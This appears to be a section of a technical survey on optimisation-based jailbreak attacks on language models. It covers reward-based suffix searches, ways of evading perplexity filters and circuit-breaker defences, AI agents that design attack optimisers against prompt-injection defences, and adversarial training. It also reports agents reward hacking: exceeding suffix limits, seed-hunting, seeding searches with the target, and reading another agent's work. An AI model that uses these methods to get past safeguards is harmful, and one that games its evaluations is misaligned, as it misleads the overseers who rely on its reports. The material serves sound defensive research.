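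Repeated testing may account for part of DTA's success. After every gradient step, DTA generates a test reply and stops if the judge rates it harmful enough, which gives it up to 200 attempts per request. If each reply had a 2% chance of passing, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 passed. Running COLD-Attack with its fixed target and the same stopping rule would show how much DTA's targets contribute.

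Xiu and colleagues report that DTA took 3.7 hours for 100 requests, compared with 10.2 hours for COLD-Attack and 53.6 for GCG. Each method ran at its recommended settings, so we can't tell from these times which would do best with equal computation. DTA's 200 steps are also not comparable with GCG's 1,000, because a DTA step includes generating and judging a reply, while a GCG step tests hundreds of candidates.

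AdvPrefix, an earlier method by Zhu and colleagues, chooses several openings before the search starts. It looks for openings that are fairly likely under the model and usually lead to compliance when written into the reply, so it accounts for both P(t) and what follows t. In the DTA experiments, it averaged 63.8% on HarmBench.

### Rewarding replies instead of forcing one

A more general approach is to drop the target and maximise the expected score of the model's replies:

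J(x) = ∑ P(y | x) R(y)

Here x is the suffix, the sum runs over all possible replies y, and R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge is well calibrated, J(x) is the probability of a harmful reply, which is much closer to what the attacker wants.

The difficulty is that nobody can sum over all replies, and one cannot simply follow the gradient through a sampled reply because sampling picks discrete tokens. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, avoids this with an identity from calculus, ∇P = P∇log P. Applying it to the sum gives

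∇J(x) = ∑ P(y | x) R(y) ∇log P(y | x)

This is an average over replies, so a sample of replies can estimate it. The estimate is noisy, and a common remedy is to compare each reply's score with the others'. For K replies with scores R₁ to R_K, the estimate becomes

∑ᵢ (Rᵢ − average of the other scores) × ∇log P(yᵢ | x)

Suppose the model produces three replies to the poem request, with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search should make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. If all three had the same score, every weight would be zero and the estimate would give no guidance. To avoid this, the REINFORCE attack adds an imaginary extra reply with a score of 0.1, so that the search moves away from the replies if all are harmless and towards them if all are harmful.

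The token-forcing loss for a target yᵢ is −log P(yᵢ | x), so the new objective is a weighted sum of token-forcing losses whose targets and weights change during the search. Any optimiser that can minimise the old loss can also minimise the new objective, which reduces to the old loss when there is a single fixed target with a weight of one.

Random sampling alone would work badly at the start, when almost every reply is a refusal. The search therefore uses up to four chosen replies at each step: the usual fixed opening with the model's continuation, the greedy reply, one random reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. This biases the estimate but gives the search a harmful example to work towards from the beginning.

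The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed target | PGD, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The reward helped both optimisers on every model, and it doubled GCG's success on Llama 3. In one logged attack on that model, a random reply was harmful at step 7 and the greedy reply at step 17. The loss on the fixed target opening fell at first but rose again once the greedy reply was harmful, so the attack succeeded without making that opening very likely.

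In the GCG comparison, the same judge supplied the reward and scored the results, so the search may have found replies that exploit the judge's mistakes. This is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because they were still large on three of the five models in the PGD runs, where a different judge supplied the reward. The new version of GCG also returns the best suffix from the whole run, chosen partly on judged replies, and this kind of selection produced nearly all of RAILS's advantage over GCG.

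Most of the new objective's benefit comes from using it to choose between candidates. On Llama 3, the gradient of the old fixed-target loss was good enough for proposing swaps, as long as the new objective was used to select among them. Even random swaps selected this way did much better than ordinary GCG. This fits the earlier evidence that GCG needs its gradient only as a rough filter.

The team also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its internal activations when it starts producing harmful text. GCG with the fixed target succeeded 2% of the time, and the reward raised this to 23%. The paper's headline figure of 50% used better starting replies, taken from successful attacks on the undefended Llama 3, and covers only the requests for which such replies existed. The search and the 20-token suffix length were unchanged, so a defence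 that seemed almost perfect against the standard loss was much weaker against a different one.

The reward takes more compute mainly because the texts are longer. A fixed target has about 20 tokens, while the sampled replies have up to 128, and GCG must score every candidate on two or three of them. If the template, request and suffix take 60 tokens, an ordinary evaluation processes 80. Early in the attack, the new version scores two replies of 40 tokens each and processes 200 tokens, because the 60-token prompt is repeated for each reply. With three full replies it would process 564, about seven times as many as ordinary GCG. Generating the replies and running the judge add less compute, because they happen once per step rather than once per candidate.

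Extra computation does not explain the whole gain. The team ran ordinary GCG for ten times its usual number of steps on 50 requests and compared its success rate over time with that of the reward-based attacks. On Llama 3, the reward-based attacks had a higher success rate for most of the run.

### Changing one part at a time

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight published improvements to jailbreak attacks separately, which makes it easier to see where the gains come from. They ran all the attacks on Gemma-3-12B, and the basic version used the MAC optimiser with a fixed opening as the target. They optimised suffixes for 15 harmful instructions with three random seeds each, then tried every suffix on 100 new instructions. Each suffix's score is its average jailbreak score on the new instructions, so it measures transfer between requests.

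Changing the loss gave no consistent gain. The CW loss, which stops rewarding a target token once it is the model's top choice, did slightly worse than the basic loss. Adding a term that increases the model's attention to the suffix also did slightly worse. Adding a term that steers activations along the refusal direction did slightly better.

Changing the target helped much more. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the standard opening with the reply that a jailbroken copy of Gemma gave to the same request, which raised the median score to more than 1.5 times the basic version's. Matching the jailbroken copy's output scores worked about as well as matching its text.

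These results are consistent with those for REINFORCE, which also changes the loss. The losses that failed to help still targeted the same fixed opening, whereas REINFORCE replaces it with replies the model actually gives. Both studies therefore suggest that the target is the problem. The gain that Sitawarin and colleagues got from adding a space to Llama 2's targets also fits this explanation. The evidence from Gemma is still limited to one model and one optimiser, and an attacker needs the model's weights to make a jailbroken copy.

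The highest scores came from the handwritten template of the original random search attack. That template barely needs an optimised suffix, so a high success rate can be weak evidence about the optimiser.

### Adding readability to the loss

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. The standard measure is perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens,

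log(perplexity) = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds the highest perplexity in a set of ordinary harmful requests. A stricter version splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's perplexity exceeds the limit. In tests on five models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of GCG's attacks, and the windowed version let through none.

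An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss. Jain and colleagues did this with

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

where L_target is the token-forcing loss, L_ppl measures the perplexity of the suffix, and α sets the balance between them. They tried values of α from 0 to 1. At 0.1, nearly all attacks passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and they were hardly more effective than the request with no suffix at all. Larger values made the attack weaker still. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat, but only 32% of the shorter attacks passed the windowed filter.

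The windowed version of the filter also flagged about 9% of harmless instructions on average, which Jain and colleagues thought too many for a filter that blocks whatever it flags.

They expected an image attack to satisfy a combined loss like this one quickly. Some small change to an image lowers both terms unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, whereas each swap in a suffix changes both terms by a large amount.

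By a rough calculation, few swaps both improve the attack and keep the text readable. A 20-token suffix on Llama 2 has 639,980 possible single-token swaps. If 1% of them lower the token-forcing loss, 0.2% keep the text fluent, and the two properties are independent, only about 13 swaps do both. A batch of 512 random candidates would include one of those 13 about once every hundred steps. Using the gradient to choose candidates raises this chance, but the gradient ranks tokens poorly even for a single loss.

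Favouring fluent text also makes it harder to search by changing one word at a time. "Once upon a time" and "long ago in spring" are both fluent, but changing the first into the second word by word passes through "long upon a time", which is not. A search that weights fluency heavily enough will reject that step and never reach the second phrase.

By the same calculation, a batch of 512 drawn only from the 1,280 or so swaps that keep the text fluent would contain about five of the useful ones. The bottleneck may therefore be how GCG proposes candidates, and a search that proposes fluent text from the start could do much better.

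### Whether the 2023 result still holds

Nobody seems to have made GCG work well with the same weighted loss and filter, so the narrow result still stands. But available optimisers can now produce text that is both readable and effective, contrary to the broader conclusion.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* treats readability as a rule for candidates and leaves the loss alone. Its filter doesn't use a neural network. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and estimates the probability of token b after token a as

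P(b | a) = (count of a followed by b) / (count of a)

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. A prompt fails if the perplexity of any eight-token window exceeds 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. Looking up a pair takes almost no computation, so the attacker can check candidates without running a model.

The adapted GCG samples only swaps that pass the filter. An adapted version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search accepts a swap only if it passes the filter and lowers the loss. Without these changes, the filter blocked nearly all of both methods' attacks. With them, average success over ten models fell only from 28% to 24% for GCG and from 89% to 82% for random search. The GCG result is cleaner evidence, because random search used the handwritten template.

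However, this filter is very permissive. The pair counts use Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The limit is higher than that, so a text can pass with many odd token pairs. When the team tightened the limit so that 5% of ordinary text would fail, random search succeeded on no more than about 25% of requests with Llama 2. Even the permissive filter rejected 29% of test requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish.

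The team also attacked Llama 2 behind a windowed perplexity filter like the one Jain and colleagues used, with perplexity measured by Llama 2 itself. Random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, compared with 90% without the filter. The median attack took about seven times as much computation, because the search had to run the model to check readability. The team argues that such a filter can create a false sense of security, because it makes attacks require more computation but doesn't prevent them.

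This directly challenges the 2023 result, but the two tests differ in important ways. The later filter was set to pass 99.9% of harmless prompts, while the original flagged about one in eleven of them. The later attack also benefited from the template, which is fluent text.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) tested a much stricter filter in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. Their method, GCD, gets candidates from a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens at any position using the text on both sides. An ordinary language model predicts only from the text to the left, so it is less suited to replacing a word in the middle of a sentence.

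GCD starts with 80 blank positions. At each step it does the following:

1. Pick a random quarter of the positions and ask the diffusion model for the 32 most likely tokens at each.
2. Make candidates from a random tenth of these proposals, which gives a batch of 64.
3. Have the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks in each candidate, so that the target model can read a complete draft.
4. Score each draft on the token-forcing loss plus a small penalty for perplexity, and keep the token swap from the best one.

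The search needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. Filling the blanks with drafts helps because the target model was never trained to process text with blanks in it. When Turbal and colleagues deleted the blanks instead, the success rate on Llama 3 fell from 85% to 65%.

The filter rejects any prompt with higher perplexity than 90% of real user prompts, so it would also block one normal prompt in ten. The success rates below are for 48 harmful requests.

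| Model | GCG | GCG with filter | GCD | GCD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 0% | 71% | 71% |

The filter blocked every successful GCG attack but did not reduce GCD's success. GCD also reached a lower token-forcing loss than GCG on Llama 3 (0.073 compared with 0.288), so in this test fluency did not worsen performance on the main objective.

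GCD needed the perplexity penalty as well as fluent proposals. Without the penalty, the average perplexity of its prompts on Llama 3 rose from 78 to 949, and success under the filter fell from 85% to 17%. Evidently, choosing among many likely tokens by attack loss alone can still produce strange text. A weighted sum of two losses, much like the one that failed in 2023, therefore works when the candidates are already mostly fluent.

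The comparison between GCD and GCG exaggerates the difference between their searches. Turbal and colleagues ran all models in compressed 4-bit format and stopped every attack after an hour. GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0% under these conditions but 25% on the uncompressed model. GCD also used a judge to evaluate full replies and kept only the most promising prompts for a final selection. Different methods for this selection gave similar results, between 83% and 92% on Llama 3, but all of them chose from prompts a judge had already scored.

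GCD also has more freedom than a suffix search because it chooses all 80 tokens of the prompt, while Jain and colleagues could add at most 20 tokens after an unchanged request. When GCD rewrites the request, the model may comply with a milder question than the attacker meant to ask. Turbal and colleagues checked for this with StrongREJECT, which scores how fully a reply answers the original request, and GCD averaged 0.72 out of 1 on Llama-3-8B. Running GCD on a 20-token suffix after a fixed request would show whether it succeeds because it makes better proposals or because it can change more text.

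## Optimisers designed by AI agents

People designed nearly every optimiser described so far, usually by changing one part of an earlier method and measuring the result. In *Claudini*, AI agents did this work. They had to write search algorithms that reached a low token-forcing loss, and wrote no attack text themselves. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop, but its coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreak prompts.

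### The loop

The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code with access to a GPU cluster. It started with working code for the published optimisers and their scores, and then repeated four steps:

1. Read the earlier results, the code and a log of its own attempts.
2. Choose a change and write a new optimiser in Python.
3. Run the optimiser on a few training targets under a fixed FLOP budget.
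4. Log the idea behind it and what to try next.

The random-target run followed the same rules as the benchmark of human methods. The agent ran 100 experiments: 19 on Qwen-2.5-7B, 44 on Llama-2-7B and 37 on Gemma-7B, with five training targets on each model. The researchers moved it to the next model when progress stalled. They then scored its optimisers on new targets, and on two models it had never used, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

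The agent could rewrite the algorithm, while Optuna could only change the settings of the human-designed methods, though it had far more trials to do so. The agent's run needed five A100 GPUs and a $200 subscription.

### The parts of the best optimiser

The agent's best optimiser, claude_v82, has three parts. Its base is ADC, the continuous relaxation that runs several searches from different random starts and gradually forces each position towards a single token.

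The second part is a change to how ADC combines the losses of its K searches. ADC averages them, so each search receives only 1/K of its own gradient and takes steps of size η/K, where η is the learning rate. The default values, a learning rate of 160 and 16 searches, give a step of 10. Cutting the number of searches to 8 would double the step to 20, so changing one setting disturbs the other. The agent summed the losses instead:

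L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K

The step size is now η regardless of the number of searches. The agent used this in claude_v63, which differs from claude_v82 only in its published settings. It kept the step size at 10 but ran 6 searches instead of 16, so the same budget allowed about 2.7 times as many steps.

The third part is a mild form of LSGM. At each of the model's modules, claude_v63 multiplies the gradient by 0.85 instead of the usual 0.5. A gradient path through ten modules keeps about 20% of its normal weight, compared with 0.1% with 0.5.

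Most of the improvement came from the rescaling. On the Qwen training targets, ADC ended at a loss of 9.11 with the summed loss alone and 0.54 with rescaling alone. The combination reached 0.12, after much more tuning. *Claudini* doesn't explain why rescaling helps ADC so much. PGD, the other modern relaxation, still ended at 8.66 with the same change.

Most of the progress also came early. Averaged over all five models and new targets, claude_v15, which has the rescaling but not the summed loss, had a loss of 1.88, and claude_v82 was only slightly better at 1.85. The later experiments lowered the loss on Qwen and Gemma-7B but raised it on the other three models.

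### Where it wins and where it loses

The best human-designed method after tuning combined LSGM and LILA and had an average loss of 2.51. An average loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of 16% per target token, about twice the probability at 2.51. The last column below gives the lowest loss that any published method, tuned or not, reached on each model.

| Model | claude_v82 | LSGM with LILA, tuned | Best published method for that model |
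|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.24 (LSGM with LILA, tuned) |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 (GCG, tuned) |
| Gemma-7B | 2.33 | 3.27 | 2.44 (MAC, tuned) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.41 | 1.86 | 0.27 (ADC, default settings) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 (LSGM with LILA, tuned) |
| Average | 1.85 | 2.51 | 2.00 |

On Llama 2, claude_v82 did worse than even GCG with default settings, which reached 4.15. This is surprising because the agent ran more experiments on Llama 2 than on any other model. One of its first designs, a version of GCG with rescaled and averaged gradients, reached 3.97 there, which is better than both but still worse than tuned GCG. By its sixth experiment, the agent had found that ADC with rescaling worked very well on Qwen, and its best later designs built on that. If it had started on Llama 2, it might have built on GCG instead.

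Much of the lead comes from Qwen. Without that model, the averages are 2.25 for claude_v82 and 2.58 for the tuned human method. Picking the best published method for each model gives an average of 2.00, close to the agent's 1.85. This slightly favours the human methods, because they are picked using the same scores that are then averaged. Picking among the agent's designs in the same way gives 1.53. On the two models the agent never used, claude_v82 still leads, with an average of 1.09 against 1.94 for the tuned human method.

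The optimisers also worked on a task with meaningful text. The attack had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted documents, output the single word "Hacked". On 50 documents, claude_v63 succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned human-designed method, a difference too large to be chance. The team included claude_v63 in the evaluation partly because it did well on this test, but claude_v82, which they chose by its loss on random targets, still reached 98%. The agent's best optimisers also succeeded more often than existing ones against a safeguard model, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe.

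In the Meta-SecAlign test, the team fed the optimised tokens straight into the model without converting them to text and back, so some of the suffixes might fail if an attacker had to type them.

### How much came from people

The agent's success depended heavily on the library of published methods. Its lowest loss on the Qwen training targets was 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. The best published method reached 3.78 with default settings and 1.70 after an ordinary search for better ones. Starting from GCG alone, the agent therefore improved on years of published variants at their default settings, but not on the best one after tuning.

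The team repeated the Qwen run with other agents:

| Designer | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| People (LSGM), tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| People (LSGM), default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi and Claude independently arrived at the same algorithm, ADC with LSGM, differing only in settings. ADC and LSGM both date from 2024, so a person could have combined them two years earlier. GLM-5.1 did worse than tuning, so running an agent does not guarantee a strong optimiser.

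The agents invented little. In Claude's random-target run, at least 86 of the 124 recorded versions changed only the settings of an earlier one, and most of the others merged published methods. The newer ideas were mainly ways to escape a local optimum, such as replacing some tokens at random when a search had stopped improving. On Qwen, the two main designs of this kind reached 0.37 and 0.90, so neither beat claude_v82.

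*Claudini* suggests that the set-up may have limited how novel the optimisers were. Every experiment was a complete attack run, whereas a person would also try half-formed ideas and study why a search fails. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) offers some support for this. One system that spent more reasoning on each algorithm did better with 110 candidates than another did with 1,487, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

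In a study of defences, by contrast, giving agents human ideas to start from did not help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to reduce faults such as deception. The best of these methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But these agents searched the literature themselves, so they already had access to published work. An agent restricted to GCG lacked both that access and working code for the other methods.

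### Reward hacking

The agents sometimes engaged in reward hacking, lowering the measured loss without improving the optimiser. In the first run on the safeguard model, Claude had stopped making real progress by about version 95 of 189. It then lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the optimisers did no better on new requests.

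Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start the search from a suffix already containing the target. This shortcut gave almost perfect scores even on new targets, so a held-out test of the same kind could not reveal it. The problem showed up in the test on Meta-SecAlign, where the version using the shortcut did worse than the tuned human-designed methods.

In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered a Claude agent using the same GPUs, then read that agent's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

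These incidents make the training losses poor evidence on their own. The main results are more trustworthy because they come from new targets, unfamiliar models and a different task. Automatic checks for cheating can also help, but they use part of the budget. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, these checks improved one model's results but lowered scores when there was no cheating to catch.

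### A later run with a stronger agent

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a newer agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, to attack HoS, their own defence against prompt injection. HoS learns how much attention each part of the model should pay to untrusted text. Several of them had also worked on *Claudini*, so this is not an independent replication.

The team fixed everything that might let the agent cheat, including the random seed, the suffix length, the budget and the test for success. They also asked for different kinds of optimiser, not just new settings. After 50 trials they chose V38, which was another recombination. It starts from Kimi's version of ADC with LSGM and keeps the four best suffixes that survive conversion to text and back. Every 16 steps it tries to improve one of them with single-token swaps, much as GCG does.

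On 100 tasks from InjecAgent, which tests whether planted text can make a model misuse a tool, Kimi's original optimiser broke HoS 2% of the time. The new version, V38, broke it 90% of the time with the same budget. Success against the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%, so much of the gain came from handling this kind of task better rather than from exploiting a particular weakness of HoS.

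The run also showed that the optimiser with the lowest loss is not always the most successful. The version with the lowest average loss, 0.245, succeeded on none of the six development tasks, while V38, with a loss of 0.344, succeeded on three. The low-loss version used an approximate gradient for HoS. Its suffixes made the target likely when the model was given the earlier target tokens, but never made the model write the complete tool call itself.

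Tool calls are much harder to force than a single word. When Shilov and colleagues ran V38 on Meta-SecAlign-70B, it succeeded on only 6 of 20 tasks, even with five times the budget that had achieved 100% in the "Hacked" test. The suffixes also had to survive conversion to text. The earlier 100% is strong evidence that the agents' optimisers beat the human ones on the same task, but it doesn't mean they can make this model do anything an attacker wants.

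### A minimum test for defences

*Claudini* argues that no new defence can credibly be called robust unless it withstands attacks designed by such agents. An agent can adapt an attack to a defence at moderate cost, so researchers have less excuse for testing only with GCG's default settings. New attacks should likewise be compared with baselines that an agent has tuned.

The HoS results support the proposal. With Kimi's original optimiser, the defence would have looked almost unbreakable on InjecAgent. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, without access to the defended model's weights, also succeeded at most 10% of the time on the same 100 tasks. V38's 90% success rate includes any task where at least one suffix found during the search worked. The rate was still 84% when only the final suffix was counted.

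HoS did provide some protection. V38 needed about three times as much computation to break half the tasks with HoS as with SecAlign or no defence. This kind of test can measure how much more computation an attack needs when a defence is present, which is more informative than a success rate at a single amount of computation.

Passing such a test would still be limited evidence of robustness, because the result depends on the agent, as GLM-5.1's poor performance shows, and on whether the loss guides the search towards attacks that work. A useful report would state the agent, the number of experiments, the budget per attack and the results on tasks the agent had not seen. The standard will also need to rise as agents improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that stronger attacker models already break more defences when agents write the injection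 text themselves.

The test takes a lot of compute on large models, so Shilov and colleagues could run only 20 tasks on a 70-billion-parameter model. V38 succeeded on 6 tasks when the model was defended with SecAlign and on 7 when it was defended with HoS. A difference of one task is too small to show which defence is better.

### A hard problem or too little engineering

Published optimisers may be weak because the search problem is hard, or because too few people had worked on the engineering. The agents' results are good evidence that a lack of engineering work was part of the reason. In a handful of experiments, the agents found a combination of two ideas from 2024 that cut the loss on Qwen to a fraction of what any published method had reached with the same computation.

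Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest why nobody had tried it. The code for most optimisers is scattered across separate projects, each tied to particular models and tasks, so combining two methods or comparing them fairly takes a lot of work. Improvements also spread slowly. For example, attacks on search systems still mostly use older optimisers than jailbreaks do, although the underlying optimisation problem is the same.

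The agents did not have to overcome this obstacle themselves, because the *Claudini* team had already rewritten 33 methods in a common format with a single score. That preparation probably helped. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) found that AI agents could break 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. Newer agents would probably do better, but the difference suggests that untidy code was a serious obstacle for agents as well as people.

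Other results suggest that the problem is inherently hard. Forty-four experiments on Llama 2 produced no optimiser that beat tuned GCG on that model, and the agents found no new principle that made the search easy. The agents were also competing for the lowest loss at a fixed budget, so their results reflect strength more than efficiency. On a 7-billion-parameter model, that budget allows roughly 70,000 gradient steps, each with a check on real tokens, while an attack on an image classifier needs between one and five. Better engineering made the search much stronger on some models, but it still takes far more compute than attacking images.

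## What adversarial training needs from an optimiser

The amount of compute a search needs matters most in adversarial training. A tester runs an optimiser once per request and can wait an hour for the result, but a developer who trains on attacks needs a new attack for almost every training example. The model also changes after each training step. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this would require strong and efficient optimisers, which nobody had for chat models. Most of the progress since then has come from training on something other than optimised text attacks.

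### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training chooses the model's weights θ by solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y is the answer the model should give, δ is a change the attacker may make to the input, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For an image, δ is a small change to the pixels, while for a suffix attack, x + δ is the request followed by the suffix.

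With image classifiers, the attack usually pushes the model away from the right answer in whatever direction works best. With language models, developers aim it at a particular bad reply. For each request they supply a refusal y and a target ŷ, search for the δ that makes ŷ most likely, and then change the weights to reduce

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

Suppose a model should refuse requests for poems, but an attack raises the probability of "Sure, here is a poem" to 60% and leaves the refusal at 30%. The loss, −log p(refusal) + log p(target), is 1.20 − 0.51 = 0.69. If training brings the refusal to 95% and the target to 1%, the loss falls to −4.55. The loss has no lower bound, so training could keep making the target less likely at the expense of everything else the model does. Some developers therefore stop the penalty at a cut-off. They also add ordinary conversations to the training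 data, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

Adversarial training needs a strong optimiser because it corrects the model only on the inputs that the optimiser finds. If the search stops short of the maximum, it underestimates the worst-case loss, and training on its results may not lower that loss. For example, if the best suffix gives the target output a probability of 60% and a weak optimiser finds only one with 5%, training may reduce the 5% to zero and leave the 60% unchanged. The optimiser also has to use little compute, because each update to the weights can make earlier suffixes useless, and the search then has to be run again.

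### What GCG would add to a training run

Ordinary training computes one gradient per example. Adversarial training for images computes fewer than ten more, so it needs at most about ten times as much computation.

A standard GCG run takes as much computation as about 257,500 forward passes, while an ordinary training step takes about three per example. Running GCG from scratch on 10,000 examples would therefore add about 2.6 billion forward passes to a training run that otherwise needs about 30,000, increasing the total computation by a factor of about 86,000.

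Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that each GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. At that speed, one pass through a dataset of 10,000 attacks takes about 3,300 GPU-hours, or 17 days on eight GPUs. A large company could afford this once, but few academic groups could, and developers normally have to repeat a training run many times to find good settings.

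### Human-written attacks as a substitute

Jain and colleagues avoided the search by training on attacks that people had already written. They fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on instruction data. A fifth of the time, they replaced the instruction example with a harmful prompt from Anthropic's collection and used an apology as the correct answer. They then tested the models with and without optimised suffixes.

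| Training | Success without a suffix | Success with an optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, instruction data only | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA, harmful prompts mixed in | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca (the first model), trained further with the mix | 89% | 95% |

Training on human-written attacks gave almost no protection against optimised ones, but the trained models also complied with 89% to 94% of harmful requests without any attack. They had barely learned to refuse, so the experiment cannot show whether refusals learned from human-written attacks would carry over to optimised suffixes.

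The team also tried a harsher version that made the harmful replies in the dataset less likely. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With fewer harmful prompts in the mix, it repeated a single token.

### A pool of suffixes that ages with the model

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, the first clearly successful method for training a chat model on GCG attacks. R2D2 relies on each training step changing the model only slightly, so a suffix that worked before the step is a good place to start the next search.

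R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 requests with their suffixes. At each training step it does the following:

1. Pick eight of the 180 at random.
2. Improve each suffix with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the weights to make the target less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.

Adversarial training resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the suffixes varied. Its 500 training steps use 20,000 GCG steps in total, as many as 40 ordinary runs. Attacking each example from scratch would have taken 4,000 runs. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

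GCG succeeded against the resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B, 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every attack in the study succeeded less often against the new model than against Zephyr, a similar model without the adversarial training. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as TAP and PAIR, which use a language model to write prompts. ADC, a relaxation method, later succeeded against the new model far more often than GCG had.

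R2D2 also made the model less useful, which the original tests missed. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) points out that researchers had been testing safety with the chat template and usefulness without it. With the template on, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that were worded like the harmful ones.

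### Attacking the embeddings

In May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues removed the token search from training altogether. Their attack leaves the request's tokens alone and adds a small vector δᵢ to each token's embedding. It takes ten steps of

δ ← δ + α sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

where α is the step size, and keeps each δᵢ shorter than a limit ε. The limit is between 5% and 10% of a typical embedding's length.

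The discretisation gap, which limited GBDA, does not arise during training. The attack only needs to produce a useful update to the weights, so the trainer never has to convert the vectors to tokens.

The drawback is that the training no longer covers the attacks that matter. A perturbation 5% to 10% as long as a token's embedding is usually too small to turn it into another token, and the attack adds no suffix. A model could in principle resist all such small changes and still fail on a 20-token suffix, so experiments have to test whether resistance carries over.

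Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses the refusal and target terms above, with cut-offs, plus ordinary conversations. CAPO doesn't need the conversations because its loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. They calculate that an attack in R2D2 takes 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes as one of theirs. Five GCG steps with 512 candidates take 2,570 passes, while ten embedding steps take 20. R2D2's whole training took 299 times as many passes as theirs.

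They report large gains against GCG and two other text attacks on models from five families. Later results are more mixed. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on 40 HarmBench requests, using both released models and models they had retrained with the public code.

| Model | No adversarial training | CAT, released | CAT, retrained | MixAT, released |
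|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 77.5% | 15% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | not tested | 32.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5% | 30% | 32.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 12.5% |

CAT greatly improved the two weakly protected models, bringing them to about Llama 2's starting level, but had no measurable effect on Llama 2 itself. Llama 3 retrained with the same code did much worse than the released model, though the differences there amount to a few requests out of 40.

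*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit on Llama-3-8B, where CAT cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4% on 100 requests. Its version of CAT removed the cut-offs and the limit ε, so only the number of steps constrained the attack. The details of training evidently matter, but resistance to embedding attacks often carries over to suffixes.

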